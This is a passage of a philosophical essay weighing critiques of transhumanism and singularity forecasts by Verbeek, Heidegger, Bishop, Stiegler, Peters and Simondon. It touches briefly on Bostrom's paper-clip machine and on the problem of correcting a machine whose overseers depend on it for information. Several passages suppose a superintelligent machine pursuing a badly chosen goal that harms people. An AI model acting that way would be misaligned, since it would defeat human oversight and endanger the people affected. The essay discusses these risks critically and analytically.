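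An ultrasound scanner turns reflected sound into a selective picture that somebody has to interpret. An 11-week fetus is about 8.5 centimetres long and weighs 30 grams, yet on the screen it looks as large as a newborn. It also seems to float in space, apart from the woman's body. Parents can often learn its sex and start calling it by name. In Verbeek's terms, the fetus comes to appear as a person. It also appears as a patient, because the same examination produces measurements and estimates of risk.

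Above all, the scan means that parents must decide about the life of their unborn child. Even refusing it is a decision, which they may have to defend where most couples have the scan and many people think it irresponsible not to. If the result is worrying, they face further decisions, including whether to have amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Only this test can give certainty about Down's syndrome, but it causes a miscarriage in about one case in 250. Verbeek points out that this risk is often higher than the risk that the child has the syndrome.

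An instrumentalist can reasonably explain part of this, but not the new duty. Parents have always wanted healthy children and feared suffering, so perhaps the scanner gave them information and an option, and they acted on values they already held. But nobody could have blamed a couple in 1900 for failing to learn about a heart defect before birth. Verbeek's other example, taken from the philosopher Gerard de Vries, is anaesthesia. Critics at first condemned it on moral and theological grounds, while today most people would think it grossly immoral to operate without it. Here too, the dislike of pain may have stayed the same while what it required of surgeons changed.

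The examples show that devices change people's duties and how they apply their values, but it is less clear that devices change their most basic values. A planner should still worry, because a plan has to specify what to do in particular cases, and devices alter those cases. The direction of the change is also hard to predict. Verbeek observes that scans may encourage abortion, by letting parents prevent suffering, or discourage it, by strengthening their attachment to the fetus. He cites a newspaper report that the 20-week scan appeared to increase abortions for less severe defects such as a harelip. The report is weak evidence about the size of the effect, but his argument about new choices doesn't depend on it.

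### Standards borrowed from machines

Transhumanists often describe their aim as overcoming human limitations. In *What are 'biological limitations' anyway?*, Torres (2010), who also published as Philippe Verdoux, asks how they decide what counts as a limitation. Torres points out that a sea squirt can eat its own brain and a human cannot, yet nobody calls this a human limitation. An inability is a limitation only relative to some system of values. The limitations Torres found listed in transhumanist writing included slow thinking, limited memory, unreliable love, and the inability to picture a 200-dimensional sphere or remember every book in the Library of Congress.

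Torres suspects that many of these standards come from machines. The political theorist Langdon Winner called the general process "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have, until speed, efficiency and precise measurement become goals in parts of life where they once seemed out of place. Torres gives the example of two people who want love to be more reliable. One wants this because fewer painful break-ups would make people happier. The other wants it because machines are reliable and people, as a kind of machine, ought to be reliable too. Both may ask for the same treatment, but only the first has a reason that does not come from technology.

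A value's origin doesn't show whether it is a good one, and Torres accepts this. If a standard taken from machines serves human goals, people may keep it. The argument is therefore a reason to require a justification for each item on the list, but it doesn't show that any particular item is a mistake. It has little effect on Bostrom's calculation, since people wanted to escape disease and early death long before they had machines to imitate. It is more of a problem for those who treat faster thought or perfect recall as obviously desirable in itself.

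Torres's argument is also hard to reconcile with Verbeek's. Torres writes as a sympathizer of transhumanism and believes that technology should be a means to human or posthuman betterment. More puts goals and means in the same order, and Torres complains that transhumanists have not kept to it. Verbeek doubts that people have any ends untouched by technology to return to. If he is right, reverse adaptation is an exaggerated form of something that happens all the time, and critics need another way to tell good adaptation from bad.

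### Umbrello and Sorgner on values in design

In *Sociotechnical Infrastructures of Dominion in Sorgner's We Have Always Been Cyborgs*, Umbrello (2023) argues that design helps determine who can control a technology and for what purpose. The paper uses an example from the summer of 2022, when many Xcel Energy customers in Colorado found during a heatwave that they could not adjust the temperature in their own homes. They had joined a rewards programme, and the company had taken control of their smart thermostats, citing an energy emergency. It could not have done this with old analogue thermostats.

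Umbrello criticizes the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner, who defends a moderate transhumanism. Sorgner proposed that European states collect their citizens' digital data and use it to help pay for public health insurance. He argued that most citizens associate a longer healthy life with a better one, and that Europe will grow poorer if China collects such data and Europe doesn't. Umbrello replies that Sorgner treats the data system as a neutral tool that a democracy can choose to use well. Once the system exists, a less benevolent government can take it over, and by then much else may depend on it. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma: people cannot know the full effects of a technology until it is in use, and by then it may be very hard to remove.

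Umbrello also cites Winner's claim that the planner Robert Moses had the bridges over Long Island's parkways built too low for buses, to keep poorer and often black New Yorkers away from the beaches. Later scholars have disputed the story. Umbrello adds that the barrier weakened when more of these people could afford cars. So even if Winner's account is right, the value built into the bridges did not permanently determine their effect.

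In *Smear Gel Paper for a Contingent Marble Sculpture*, Sorgner denies that he is an instrumentalist. He says that technologies are means, but that they also change who people are and that their designs contain norms and values. A system that collects all data favours efficiency and makes authoritarian abuse more likely. He had already warned of this danger, and wants algorithms to do most of the processing so that few humans see the data. He maintains that the abuse is a risk but not inevitable, and that he sees no practical alternative to such a system for preserving Europe's quality of life.

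The reply refutes the charge that Sorgner considers technology neutral. The remaining disagreement is about whether a democracy could keep control of such a system, and settling it requires evidence about institutions more than a theory of technology. The thermostat case doesn't settle it either. It shows that a design can move control from a household to a company, but the customers' values did not change, since they still wanted a cool house.

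The Collingridge dilemma also applies to Bostrom's recommended pause. If developers paused after building the machine but before releasing it, they could learn from the real system while they could still correct it. This would help with dangers that show up in testing, but much less with changes that arise only when millions of people use a technology. For example, engineers could have tested an ultrasound scanner for years to see whether its sound waves harmed the fetus without discovering that parents would come to feel obliged to use it.

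### Possible minds and actual plans

Verbeek's argument that values and technology shape each other does not refute Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which treats goals and intelligence as independent. The thesis is only that a mind could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, and the history of human values does not rule out such a mind. If anything, the ultrasound case fits the thesis. Parents today are hardly more intelligent than parents in 1950, yet they recognize different duties, so values can change a great deal while intelligence stays about the same.

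To refute the thesis, a critic would have to show that high intelligence excludes most goals. For example, one might argue that any sufficiently intelligent being would discover moral truths and that knowing them would necessarily move it to act. Or one might try to show that a system's skill at finding means is inseparable from its ends, even in principle. Mediation theorists have studied how human ends develop together with human means, but showing that no possible mind could keep its goal fixed would take a much more general argument.

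The argument is more effective against plans to fix a machine's values in advance. If people in 1950 had given a powerful machine the permanent goal of helping expectant parents act responsibly by the standards of the time, the machine would have had no instructions about prenatal scans. Offering the scans would have changed what responsible parents were expected to do, while withholding them to preserve the old standard would have imposed the morality of 1950 on people who might have had good reason to revise it. Greater intelligence would not solve this problem, because the problem lies in the goal the machine was given.

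Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the crudest form of the mistake, since the machine would look for what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected further. But the designers would still have to choose the conditions for that reflection, including which experiences count as improving people's judgement and which as distorting it. Parents who reflect after years of routine scanning may reach different conclusions from parents with no experience of it, even if both groups know the same medical facts. The proposal could still work if the different paths led to similar conclusions, but the designers cannot assume that they would.

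Another option is to build a machine whose goals people can keep correcting. This plan accepts that values will change, so the objection doesn't apply to it in the same way. But it has a related weakness, because the people correcting the machine would rely on it for much of their information and might learn from it what to regard as a fault.

### Whether changing values can still guide technology

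Transhumanists can answer that they never assumed fixed values. Replying to Ihde in *H+: True Transhumanism* (Metanexus), More wrote that "We will co-evolve with the products of our minds". He also accepts that technologies in use can differ drastically from their designs. For instance, the particle physicists who first used the World Wide Web had no idea what would soon develop from it. Vita-More, in *Intellectual Coherence in a Complex World*, similarly describes philosophy as a practice that keeps refining its concepts rather than a fixed doctrine.

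This answers the charge that transhumanists think technology leaves its users unchanged, but it makes the word "guided" in More's definition harder to understand. More says that people would improve themselves by their own standards, but a technology that alters emotions or thinking may also alter those standards. Someone might take a treatment that removed all her ambition and afterwards sincerely judge it a great improvement, even though she would have called it a disaster beforehand. More can't settle which judgment is right by appealing to her own standards, because the treatment changed them.

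More's theory of knowledge could supply a partial answer. He favours a form of rationalism in which no belief is beyond question and people make progress by criticizing what they currently think. Applied to values, this would let someone revise any standard while relying for the moment on others. It would also give a reason to be wary of the treatment that removes ambition, if that treatment weakened the wish to question oneself. On this account, the capacity for criticism has a special status, and at least one value has to be in place before the technology.

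Nyholm reaches a compatible conclusion from the opposite starting point. In the earlier book *On Transhumanism*, Sorgner argues that values change at every level and that none are absolute, because there is no Platonic realm of permanent values to support them. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, Nyholm calls this a false choice, since many philosophers defend generally valid moral principles without believing in such a realm. Some take moral claims to express a firm practical commitment, while others think ethics has its own standards of argument and needs no further foundation. Nyholm adds that Sorgner himself defends one substantive value, the freedom to live without interference from others, and asks why there couldn't be more.

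Sorgner and Nyholm also disagree about how to read Bostrom. Sorgner thinks Bostrom's early essays are flexible about values in the way Nietzsche was. Nyholm thinks Bostrom expects people to revise their scientific beliefs but holds firmly to critical thinking, open discussion and self-improvement. If Nyholm is right, Bostrom does settle some values in advance. That is not yet an objection, because those values are general enough to survive a good deal of technological change, though they are also too general to tell a machine what to do about prenatal scans.

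Mediation theorists face the same question about standards. Drawing on Michel Foucault's late work, Verbeek recommends that people deliberately shape how technology influences them rather than simply accept what it makes of them. Expectant parents might use ultrasound only to learn the due date, deliberately choose to have every test, or refuse scans altogether. The question for them is what kind of people they want to become through using the technology, and Verbeek says they can still draw on older ethical theories about virtue, duty and consequences to answer it.

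*Beyond the means?* (2025), an article in a Dutch university's repository, argues that mediation theory undermines its own aims. It traces the problem to Ihde and Verbeek's decision to study particular devices instead of what Heidegger called the essence of modern technology. According to the article, they gave up that more general criticism without really finding an alternative to instrumentalism, and their theory shows how appealing instrumentalism remains.

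Verbeek's advice to parents gives the criticism some support. If people decide what they want to become and then manage their devices accordingly, they are again choosing an end and arranging the means, with themselves as the thing being made. But Verbeek doesn't therefore need Heidegger's essence. He could say that the parents' idea of a good life came partly from earlier technologies and that they will revise it again, which is close to More's position. His description of ultrasound would also still hold, because the scanner changed expectant parents' situation whether or not he can say which changes were good.

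But revising values along the way takes time. Dutch parents, doctors and legislators had many years to argue about prenatal testing while people used the scans and saw the results. A fast takeoff, in Bostrom's sense, would give people only minutes or days to test their values against experience, so they would have to rely on the values they already had.

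## Readings that find a hidden metaphysics or religion in singularity writing

Some critics argue that singularity writers decided in advance what everything is, perhaps a stock of resources or a stage in the growth of intelligence, and that machines merely illustrate this belief. Their evidence comes mainly from texts. They cite what Kurzweil, More or Bostrom wrote and argue about what else these writers must believe for it to make sense.

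### Heidegger on the river and the power station

Much of this criticism draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who published the essay *The Question Concerning Technology* in 1954. Heidegger began with the instrumentalist's definition of technology as a human activity and a means to an end. He thought this definition was correct, even for a modern power station, but left out an earlier step. Before anyone builds a power station on a river, rivers must already appear to people as a source of power.

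Heidegger's example is the Rhine. An old wooden bridge joins the banks and leaves the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water pressure for turbines, which feed a grid that keeps electricity ready for use. Heidegger argued that even as a river in a landscape, the Rhine is there for the tour groups that the holiday industry sends to look at it. He called things that appear in this way "standing reserve", because they count only as stock available on demand. He called the way of seeing that turns everything into stock "enframing".

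Enframing differs from Ellul's "technique", which is a body of methods that a sociologist could trace through offices and factories. Heidegger thought enframing came before modern machines and made them possible, which is why he said that the essence of technology is nothing technological. Enframing also affects how people see one another. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he now works at the disposal of a timber industry that supplies paper mills, which supply newspapers. Heidegger worried most that people would come to see themselves as stock and forget that things had ever appeared in any other way, though he did not think this fate was inescapable.

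Passages that fit this description are easy to find in singularity writing. Kurzweil expects self-replicating machines to fill the solar system with intelligence and then spread through the universe. The philosopher Russell Blackford, in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology* (Metanexus), mentions transhumanists who imagine turning whole planets or galaxies into a material that feels bliss. In these visions, a star is unused raw material. Even Bostrom's takeoff equation has only two terms, effort and resistance to effort, and everything else in the world counts as one or the other. But every equation leaves out most of the world. A forester can calculate the timber yield of a wood and still enjoy walking in it, so a critic has to show that the writer thinks the calculation leaves out nothing important.

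### Bishop's posthuman god

In *Transhumanism, Metaphysics, and the Posthuman God* (2010), the physician and philosopher Jeffrey Bishop tried to show that transhumanism contains a hidden metaphysics. He started from Heidegger's claim that Western metaphysics is "ontotheology", meaning that it answers two questions together: what all things have in common, and which being is the highest and accounts for the rest. A medieval Christian would have said that all things are created and the highest being is the God who created them. Heidegger thought Nietzsche had given the last great answer of this kind, that everything is power seeking more power.

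Bishop argued that transhumanist philosophers treat nature, including the human body, as a set of forces that people can redirect, so that what a thing is comes down to what it can do. He called this an ontology of power. On this view, human nature is only a temporary arrangement of forces, so no one has to respect it as a limit. The highest being is the one with the most power over itself and its surroundings. No such being exists yet, so transhumanists place it in the future and set out to build it, and this posthuman takes the place that God once held. Bishop thought this led to an ethics and a politics in which people would have to violate the human beings they now are in order to transcend the human condition.

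Some transhumanist writing supports Bishop's argument. In a passage that the theologian Ted Peters (2019) quotes in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, More calls human nature "just one point along an evolutionary pathway" and says people can learn to reshape it in ways they find desirable. But someone can want to reshape human nature without holding any theory of what everything is. Blackford reduces transhumanism to the view that some such enhancement is desirable, within limits that need investigation. A person could accept that and still believe that rivers are sacred. Bishop's argument is therefore most effective against writers who do offer a theory of everything, as Kurzweil does with his six epochs.

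Bostrom's later work does not fit Bishop's claim about a posthuman god. Bishop was writing before *Superintelligence* appeared. Bostrom's paper-clip machine would be more powerful than anything else on Earth, and he presents it as a catastrophe, so he does not think that the most powerful being is the highest. A defender could reply that Bostrom still describes the machine entirely in terms of power, as skill at reaching goals, and only then asks which goal to give it. This would support Bishop's claim about ontology but not his claim about a posthuman god.

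The philosopher Michael Zimmerman goes further than Bishop. In a remark quoted in Stefan Herbrechter's *Hammering Away at the Human*, he calls a super-AI the ultimate embodiment of Heidegger's "Will to Will", a will directed only at its own increase. Good's machine, which uses its intelligence to produce more intelligence, seems to fit this description. In Bostrom's account, though, a machine would improve itself because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal, including making paper clips. An observer might struggle to tell the two machines apart, since both would spend a long time gathering resources and improving themselves.

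### Thomson on anxiety about AI

*Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (Thomson, 2025) applies Heidegger's account of technology to systems such as ChatGPT, alongside nuclear weapons and gene editing. Thomson describes technology as a historical "mode of ontological disclosure", meaning the way things make sense to people in a particular period. On this view, a new technology can change what people take themselves and other things to be without their understanding how.

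Thomson is especially interested in the alarm that AI causes. Heidegger distinguished fear, which has an object such as an approaching bear, from anxiety, which has no object and reflects a sense of no longer being at home in the world. Thomson asks whether foreboding about new technologies might be revealing in the way anxiety is. He recommends stepping back from the demand to act at once, at least briefly, to think. In 1951 Heidegger told his students that the most thought-provoking thing about their time was that "we are still not thinking", and Thomson believes this applies even more today. He expects such thinking to lead to a freer relation to technology, the "promise" in his title.

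He also contrasts AI with nuclear weapons. Once people saw that a nuclear war could end human life, the simple solution was never to use the weapons again. That solution depends on deliberate decisions by the few parties who have them. No comparable agreement exists about AI or gene editing, which people want to use for ordinary purposes such as driving and medicine.

The distinction between fear and anxiety helps explain why reassurance about one machine often fails to calm people, but it does not show whether they are safe. Bostrom worries about something definite, a powerful machine with a badly chosen goal, and the danger from such a machine does not depend on how people feel about it. Stepping back to think is also riskier if competitors continue to build, although Thomson's advice to do so briefly could fit with practical precautions.

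### Humans and tools that came into being together

Other critics argue that humans and their tools came into being together, an idea called "originary technicity". Its best-known defender, the French philosopher Bernard Stiegler, began with a Greek myth. Epimetheus gave the animals fur, claws, speed and other gifts until he had none left for humans, so his brother Prometheus stole fire and craft for them. Stiegler took this to mean that humans have no original nature, a condition he called the "default of origin".

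Stiegler combined the myth with the work of the prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan. Walking upright freed the hands to make tools, and using tools favoured further changes in the hands and brain. Tools also store knowledge outside the body, so each generation can begin with skills it did not have to invent. According to Braidotti (2016), posthumanist scholars also hold that there is no "originary humanicity", only "originary technicity".

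Transhumanists usually start with a person who has abilities and wishes, then add a device, and end with an improved person. Herbrechter, a critical posthumanist, objects that a tool is never merely an extension of a finished natural organ. Following the French philosopher Jacques Derrida, he calls it a "supplement", which completes someone who was never aware of lacking anything and so undermines the idea that anyone could be complete. For example, nobody lacks a notebook in a society without writing, but once people have notebooks, unaided memory begins to look defective. Limited memory is among the human limitations that Torres found in transhumanist writing.

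If this is right, the "unenhanced" human being in arguments about enhancement is already a product of earlier tools. The merger of people and machines that Kurzweil expects also has no clear beginning. Herbrechter illustrates the problem with Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which an ape-like ancestor picks up a bone and discovers that it can be a hammer and a weapon. A black monolith from the sky helps explain the discovery. Without the monolith, the explanation would be circular, because the tool makes the ape human, but only a creature already becoming human would use the bone as a tool.

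Tamar Sharon's *A Cartography of the Posthuman* (2012) distinguishes humanist, non-humanist and mediated perspectives on biotechnology. In a later chapter, *Towards a Non-Humanist Posthumanism*, she argues that "liberal" posthumanists rely on an instrumental model of technology and "dystopic" ones on a substantive model, and that both models assume fixed essences. A critic who wants to protect human nature from technology would then share an assumption with a transhumanist who wants to improve human nature. Sharon contrasts both models with "originary prostheticity", the idea that the human emerges from its relation to technologies. In her account, technologies shape human experience without making any one outcome inevitable.

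But transhumanists can easily use originary technicity to support their own position. If humans have always been technological, they can argue, then brain implants and uploaded minds merely continue a process that began with flint axes. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter admits that critical posthumanists have scored "a bit of an own goal" here. He thinks they accepted the idea too readily and now struggle to distinguish themselves from the transhumanists they criticize.

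Herbrechter's alternative is "originary mediality", which he develops in *Posthumanism 'Without' Technology, or How the Media Made Us Post/Human* (2024). In this account, tools and language matter because they mediate between a self and a world, both of which arise from the mediation. Making things is secondary, and other animals probably share the capacity to some degree. Herbrechter adds that calling a stone axe "technology" projects modern values into the distant past. He thus avoids suggesting that prehistory was leading toward the computer, but he also has less to say about computers in particular, since almost anything that relates a creature to its surroundings counts as a medium.

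The evidence for originary technicity supports a weaker claim than its defenders usually make. Fossils and stone tools can show that bodies and techniques changed together over a very long time, but not that a human without tools is impossible, since that depends partly on what one decides to call human. This shared history also doesn't justify the transhumanist's conclusion, because slow adaptation to stone tools is not evidence of how a fast takeoff would go.

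The idea still matters for the intelligence explosion, because if human thinking has always relied on tools and inherited knowledge, the average human in Chalmers's definition of AI is a misleading standard. People design computers with the help of libraries, instruments and colleagues, so a machine that matched one isolated brain would fall far short of human ability to design machines. It would have to match the combined ability of people and these resources, or use the resources itself. A machine could read the same libraries, so this makes premise 1 harder to satisfy but does not refute it.

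### The charge of disguised religion

Peters, a Lutheran, accused transhumanists of misplaced hope in 2008 in the Metanexus magazine *The Global Spiral*. Blackford's commentary for the IEET quotes his thesis that transhumanist assumptions about progress are naive because they ignore "the human proclivity to turn good into evil". Peters wanted geneticists and nanotechnologists to continue their research while watching constantly for destructive uses.

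Peters bases his argument on two Latin words for the future, *futurum* for one that grows out of the present and *adventus* for one that comes from God. In *H+ 2* (Patheos), he describes technological progress as *futurum* at work and says that *adventus* frees people at every moment from past causes. In 2008 he argued that transhumanists recognize only *futurum*, that anyone who does so must believe in progress, and that this belief is naive.

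Blackford accepts that most transhumanists expect the future to develop from the present by natural causes. But he points out that someone can believe this and still expect a terrible future. The idea of a very different future came from watching societies change over the last three or four centuries, and it does not imply that the changes are improvements.

Blackford then lists six "trite truths" that critics had presented to transhumanists as if they were news. Technological advances involve trade-offs, they develop in unexpected ways and find unexpected uses, implants are often obtrusive and wear out, and predictions are unreliable. People will sometimes use technology out of malice and usually out of self-interest. The last is that science fiction is one resource, though not the only one, for thinking about the future. Blackford says that transhumanists rarely state these points because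 they are too obvious. He cites Bostrom's early work on how humanity might go extinct as evidence that transhumanists take the dangers seriously.

This is a good defence of transhumanism in general but not of Kurzweil, who called AI that equals and surpasses humans "inevitable" and dated the Singularity to 2045. A writer who accepted that predictions about technology are unreliable would find it hard to justify either the word or the date. Blackford avoids this difficulty by saying that Kurzweil's ideas do not represent the movement. Peters's objection therefore still applies to Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the singularity, even if it fails against transhumanists in general.

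Peters and Blackford also disagree about human nature. Peters points to computer viruses as proof that something in the human mind leads to pure destruction. Blackford replies that most computer users never write a virus and regard those who do as pests. He is right about most people, but the number of malicious people matters less as their tools become more powerful. A single virus writer can damage millions of computers, and a more capable technology might let one person do far worse.

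By 2019 Peters had gone further, calling transhumanism "a disguised religion" with its own account of salvation. In his reading, superintelligence is the messiah, longer lives and uploaded minds offer immortality, and nanotechnology is supposed to heal the environment and end poverty. Kurzweil also gives the process a purpose, writing that the universe, like human life, exists to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge. Peters objects above all to ranking intelligence, rather than love, as the highest value, since a more intelligent being could simply be better at doing evil.

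This largely agrees with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but Bostrom looks to engineering for a remedy and Peters to divine grace. Other parts of the 2019 article are outdated. It says that no computer can handle words whose meaning depends on context, but language models now do this routinely.

Peters also says in *Technological Salvation?* that Christians can use AI and even transhumanism to carry out God's purposes. He spent more than a decade talking with transhumanists around San Francisco and helped edit a book on religious versions of their ideas. His position is friendlier to transhumanism than the charge of false religion suggests. But it also treats technology as a means to purposes that someone else has already settled, the same view that mediation theorists criticize in More.

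Some transhumanists accept part of the comparison. In *Transcending the Animal*, published in a transhumanist journal, Hopkins (2005) argues that religion and transhumanism both begin as reactions against a deflating description of people as animals. Some people, especially secular humanists, are satisfied with that description. James Hughes, in the series *Problems of Transhumanism*, traces the belief in inevitable progress to the Christian expectation of God's kingdom on Earth. He says that science supports only uncertainty about the future, and that transhumanists are torn between this uncertainty and their faith in progress. His admission makes it harder to dismiss Peters's description as an outsider's mistake.

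### What a resemblance can show

A resemblance to religious belief does not make the singularity forecast false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked theories of this kind partly because they reminded him of the biblical creation. The resemblance was real, but physicists accepted that the early universe was hot because of measurements, especially of the radiation left over from it. The strength of Good's argument about machines that design machines likewise depends on its premises, not on whether the people who repeat it hope to live forever.

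The religious comparison offers some evidence about how reliable a forecaster is. Many people have predicted that the world would be transformed within their own lifetimes, and they have a very poor record. A reader who notices the same pattern in Kurzweil has a reason to give less weight to his confidence. This applies only to claims the reader was taking on trust, so it matters much less for Chalmers, who set out his premises for anyone to check.

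Resemblances are also easy to find. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) makes this point against the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had interpreted the fear of runaway AI as Silicon Valley's unconscious picture of its own capitalism. The post mocks the method by finding a suspicious resemblance between the physicist Stephen Hawking and his theory of black holes. It then argues that the worry came from Bostrom at Oxford and from Yudkowsky, and that technology companies became interested later. A claim about where an idea came from can be wrong, and dates and places are better evidence for it than resemblances.

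Zimmerman makes a more careful historical claim in the journal *Cosmos and History*. He connects Kurzweil with "theosis", the Christian teaching that humans can become God or godlike, and traces the idea through Paul, Luther and Hegel. Hegel held that God becomes fully real as humanity reaches absolute consciousness, while in Kurzweil's version posthumans complete the process. Zimmerman concedes that writers may use this tradition without knowing it, which makes his claim harder to test. But Kurzweil's statements about the purpose of the universe support it better than a resemblance between the two stories would.

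Such readings are most useful for finding unstated premises. A critic can test a supposed premise by removing it and seeing whether the conclusion still follows. Kurzweil's growth curves are not enough to show that further acceleration is inevitable. A purpose built into evolution would supply what is missing, and without it he would have to drop the word "inevitable". Removing every trace of salvation from Good's argument, by contrast, leaves the argument unchanged.

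Claims about writers' motives require a different kind of evidence, such as how the writers respond when their predictions fail. Yudkowsky abandoned his early calculation of when the singularity would come, and Vinge said in advance what would show he was wrong. Neither behaved like a believer protecting a doctrine. Someone who postponed the date after every failure and never questioned the reasoning would fit the religious description much better.

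### When doubt is useful

Sceptics can have motives too. In 2018 the risk researcher Seth Baum warned that companies or others might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. He distinguished intellectual scepticism, which aims at understanding, from politicized scepticism, which people express in public for some other purpose. His main precedent was the tobacco industry, which from the 1950s promoted doubt about whether smoking caused cancer to avoid regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming.

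Baum explained why corporations might use doubt about superintelligence to resist regulation of AI. They could profit from the technology, there was plenty of honest doubt to exploit, and nobody could remove the uncertainty before a superintelligent machine existed. He found only hints that this had already happened. Some AI researchers seemed to play down superintelligence to protect their field, which had lost funding in the 1970s after earlier promises failed, and a few technology executives had expressed doubts that happened to suit their companies. He took no position on whether the sceptics were right.

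The opposite suspicion is also reasonable. O'Sullivan argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema) that stories about superintelligence have political effects of their own, because they draw regulators' attention toward speculative future systems. Herbrechter similarly says that if AI develops a life of its own, it will be because people and corporations want that and push the technology in that direction, not because the machines have an inner drive. A company might even benefit from telling investors that superintelligence is near while telling legislators that it is a fantasy.

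Baum's warning is especially relevant to the religious reading. An official who hears that the intelligence explosion is a substitute for heaven may conclude that the argument's premises don't need to be examined. That would benefit a company whose products should be examined, even if the critic didn't intend it.

### Essences and particular machines

The ontology-first objection also applies to some of the people who make it. Heidegger treats the power station and the airliner as two cases of enframing, and how each one works matters as little to his account as it does to Kurzweil's story of growing order. Heidegger, who had joined the Nazi party in 1933, said in a 1949 lecture that mechanized agriculture was "in essence the same" as the production of corpses in gas chambers. A theory of essence that can't distinguish farm machinery from gas chambers leaves out most of what people need to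 know about machines.

Thomson gives particular technologies much more attention. He explains that in early gene therapy a virus carried the new gene into the patient's cells, and that in some children it also activated a cancer-promoting gene and caused leukaemia. The newer method, CRISPR, uses a strand of RNA to guide an enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. This difference could determine whether a patient lives or dies, but the two methods are the same at the level of enframing because both treat the genome as material to rewrite.

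A Heideggerian can answer that these are separate questions. A study of enzymes will not explain why people came to see living things as something to redesign, and that question should be asked too. This defence is fair, but a critic who uses it can no longer blame singularity writers just for ignoring actual machines, since the critic has claimed the right to do the same. The critic has to object instead that these writers, unlike Heidegger, ignore machines while making predictions that depend on how machines work.

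Herbrechter takes the other option. He writes that there are "only technologies (not technology as such)", and that one has to look at how each technology mediates between people and their world. This is close to Verbeek's practice with the ultrasound scanner, and it would rule out both general statements about the essence of technology and general laws of accelerating progress. But Herbrechter doesn't follow this advice very far himself. The tool he discusses at greatest length is the hammer, and his examples come from a film and from Nietzsche's metaphors.

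## Simondon, Hui and Vaccari on how machines actually develop

In the 1950s the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon was already studying technologies one at a time, as Herbrechter recommends, down to the cooling fins on an engine. Simondon (1958) argued in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* that educated people value paintings as part of their culture but regard machines as useful matter without meaning. He thought ignorance of machines led people to look down on them or fear them. He proposed teaching everyone, starting in childhood, how machines work and develop.

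Simondon thought the usual practice of classifying machines by their use was misleading, because machines with the same use may have little else in common. A spring motor and a steam engine both drive things, but the spring motor works much more like a crossbow. Singularity writers classify minds by use when, like Chalmers, they measure intelligence only by behaviour. On that measure, a brain, a program of hand-written rules and a neural network could be equally intelligent. They might still improve in quite different ways, so past progress in one may be a poor guide to future progress in another.

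### How an engine becomes more concrete

In his first chapter, *Genesis of the Technical Object*, Simondon explained his central idea, concretization, the process by which the parts of a technical object come to serve several functions together. In an early petrol engine, which he called "abstract", each part does one job at its moment in the cycle and ideally has no other effect. He compared the parts to people who take turns at a task without knowing one another. In a "concrete" engine, the parts affect one another constantly, and the design makes use of these effects.

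Simondon's best example is the air-cooled engine. Burning fuel heats the cylinder head, the cap on top of the cylinder, so early engineers added metal fins solely to carry the heat into the passing air. In later engines, the fins also act as ribs that stop the head from bending under the pressure of the gas. A ribbed head can be thinner than a smooth one of the same stiffness, and thinner metal lets heat out faster, so the ribs also improve cooling. Some conflict between the two functions remains, because the best position for stiffening the head may not be the best position for catching the air. Simondon measured a machine's progress by how far engineers had reduced such conflicts.

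A more concrete machine is often simpler. Many water-cooled engines need a belt-driven pump, and if the belt fails the engine soon overheats. An air-cooled engine loses heat to the air simply by running. The diesel engine even uses heat that had been a problem. Compressing a gas heats it, and in a petrol engine this heat can make the fuel explode too violently, which limits how far engineers can compress the mixture of fuel and air. A diesel engine compresses air alone, and the heat then ignites the fuel as it enters.

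Simondon thought that reorganizations like these come in leaps, with smaller improvements in between. In an X-ray tube, for example, electrons strike a metal target, but only about 1 percent of their energy becomes X-rays. The rest becomes heat, which can melt the target. Engineers made more powerful tubes possible by spinning the target, which spreads the heat around a ring. Simondon still called this a minor improvement, because the tube wasted as much energy as before and now needed a motor, along with a safety circuit because the target melts almost at once if it stops turning. He warned that a series of minor improvements can look like steady progress while hiding the need for a new design.

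The warning applies to Kurzweil's curves, which show that performance rose but not whether the design has room to develop. He expects a new kind of circuit to replace each exhausted one, but somebody has to invent the replacement, and the curve does not explain why that should happen on time. Bostrom's "recalcitrance" has the same gap. A machine that improved itself by small adjustments might find each one harder than the last, until it found a new design and improvement became easy again. Simondon's theory does not predict how often that would happen.

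Simondon's account of design also gives a reason why Good's machines could not design by thought alone. He argued that engineers could calculate every effect inside a machine only if science were complete. Since it isn't, they find out whether the parts work well together partly by building the machine. A more intelligent designer could simulate some of these trials but, on this view, not all of them.

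### Open machines and the myth of the robot

Simondon rejected the common assumption that a more automatic machine is a more advanced one. He called automatism "a fairly low degree of technical perfection", because engineers who make a machine fully automatic have to give up many of its possible uses. In his view, a better machine is "open", meaning that it keeps what he called a margin of indetermination, a range within which outside information can still change what it does. His example was the computer of the 1950s, which could extract cube roots or translate a very simple text, depending on how people programmed it.

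In *Openness and Closure*, Morato, Viana and Reigeluth (2025) apply this distinction to current AI. Drawing on Simondon's later work, they add that people can repair, adapt and extend an open machine. A chatbot is very open to requests, since it responds to almost any of them, but much less open to repair, because most of its users cannot inspect or change how it works. Morato and colleagues describe the user of such systems as someone who supplies a script and consumes the product. They think software that explains an AI system's decisions could help, provided people can use the explanations to question and influence the system. Shallow explanations might only make people feel that they understand it.

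Simondon also wrote that there is no such thing as a robot, by which he meant the artificial person of fiction, with feelings and intentions towards humans. He thought it was no more a machine than a statue is a living being. In his view, modern culture contains two contradictory ideas about machines: that they are lifeless matter for people to use, and that they are robots that may rebel. People then talk of keeping machines in the service of man, as if enslaving them would prevent the rebellion.

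This is a good criticism of many films, but it does not refute Bostrom, whose paper-clip machine needs no feelings about people to harm them. Whether engineers could build such a machine depends on how it would work, and Simondon wanted people to ask that kind of question.

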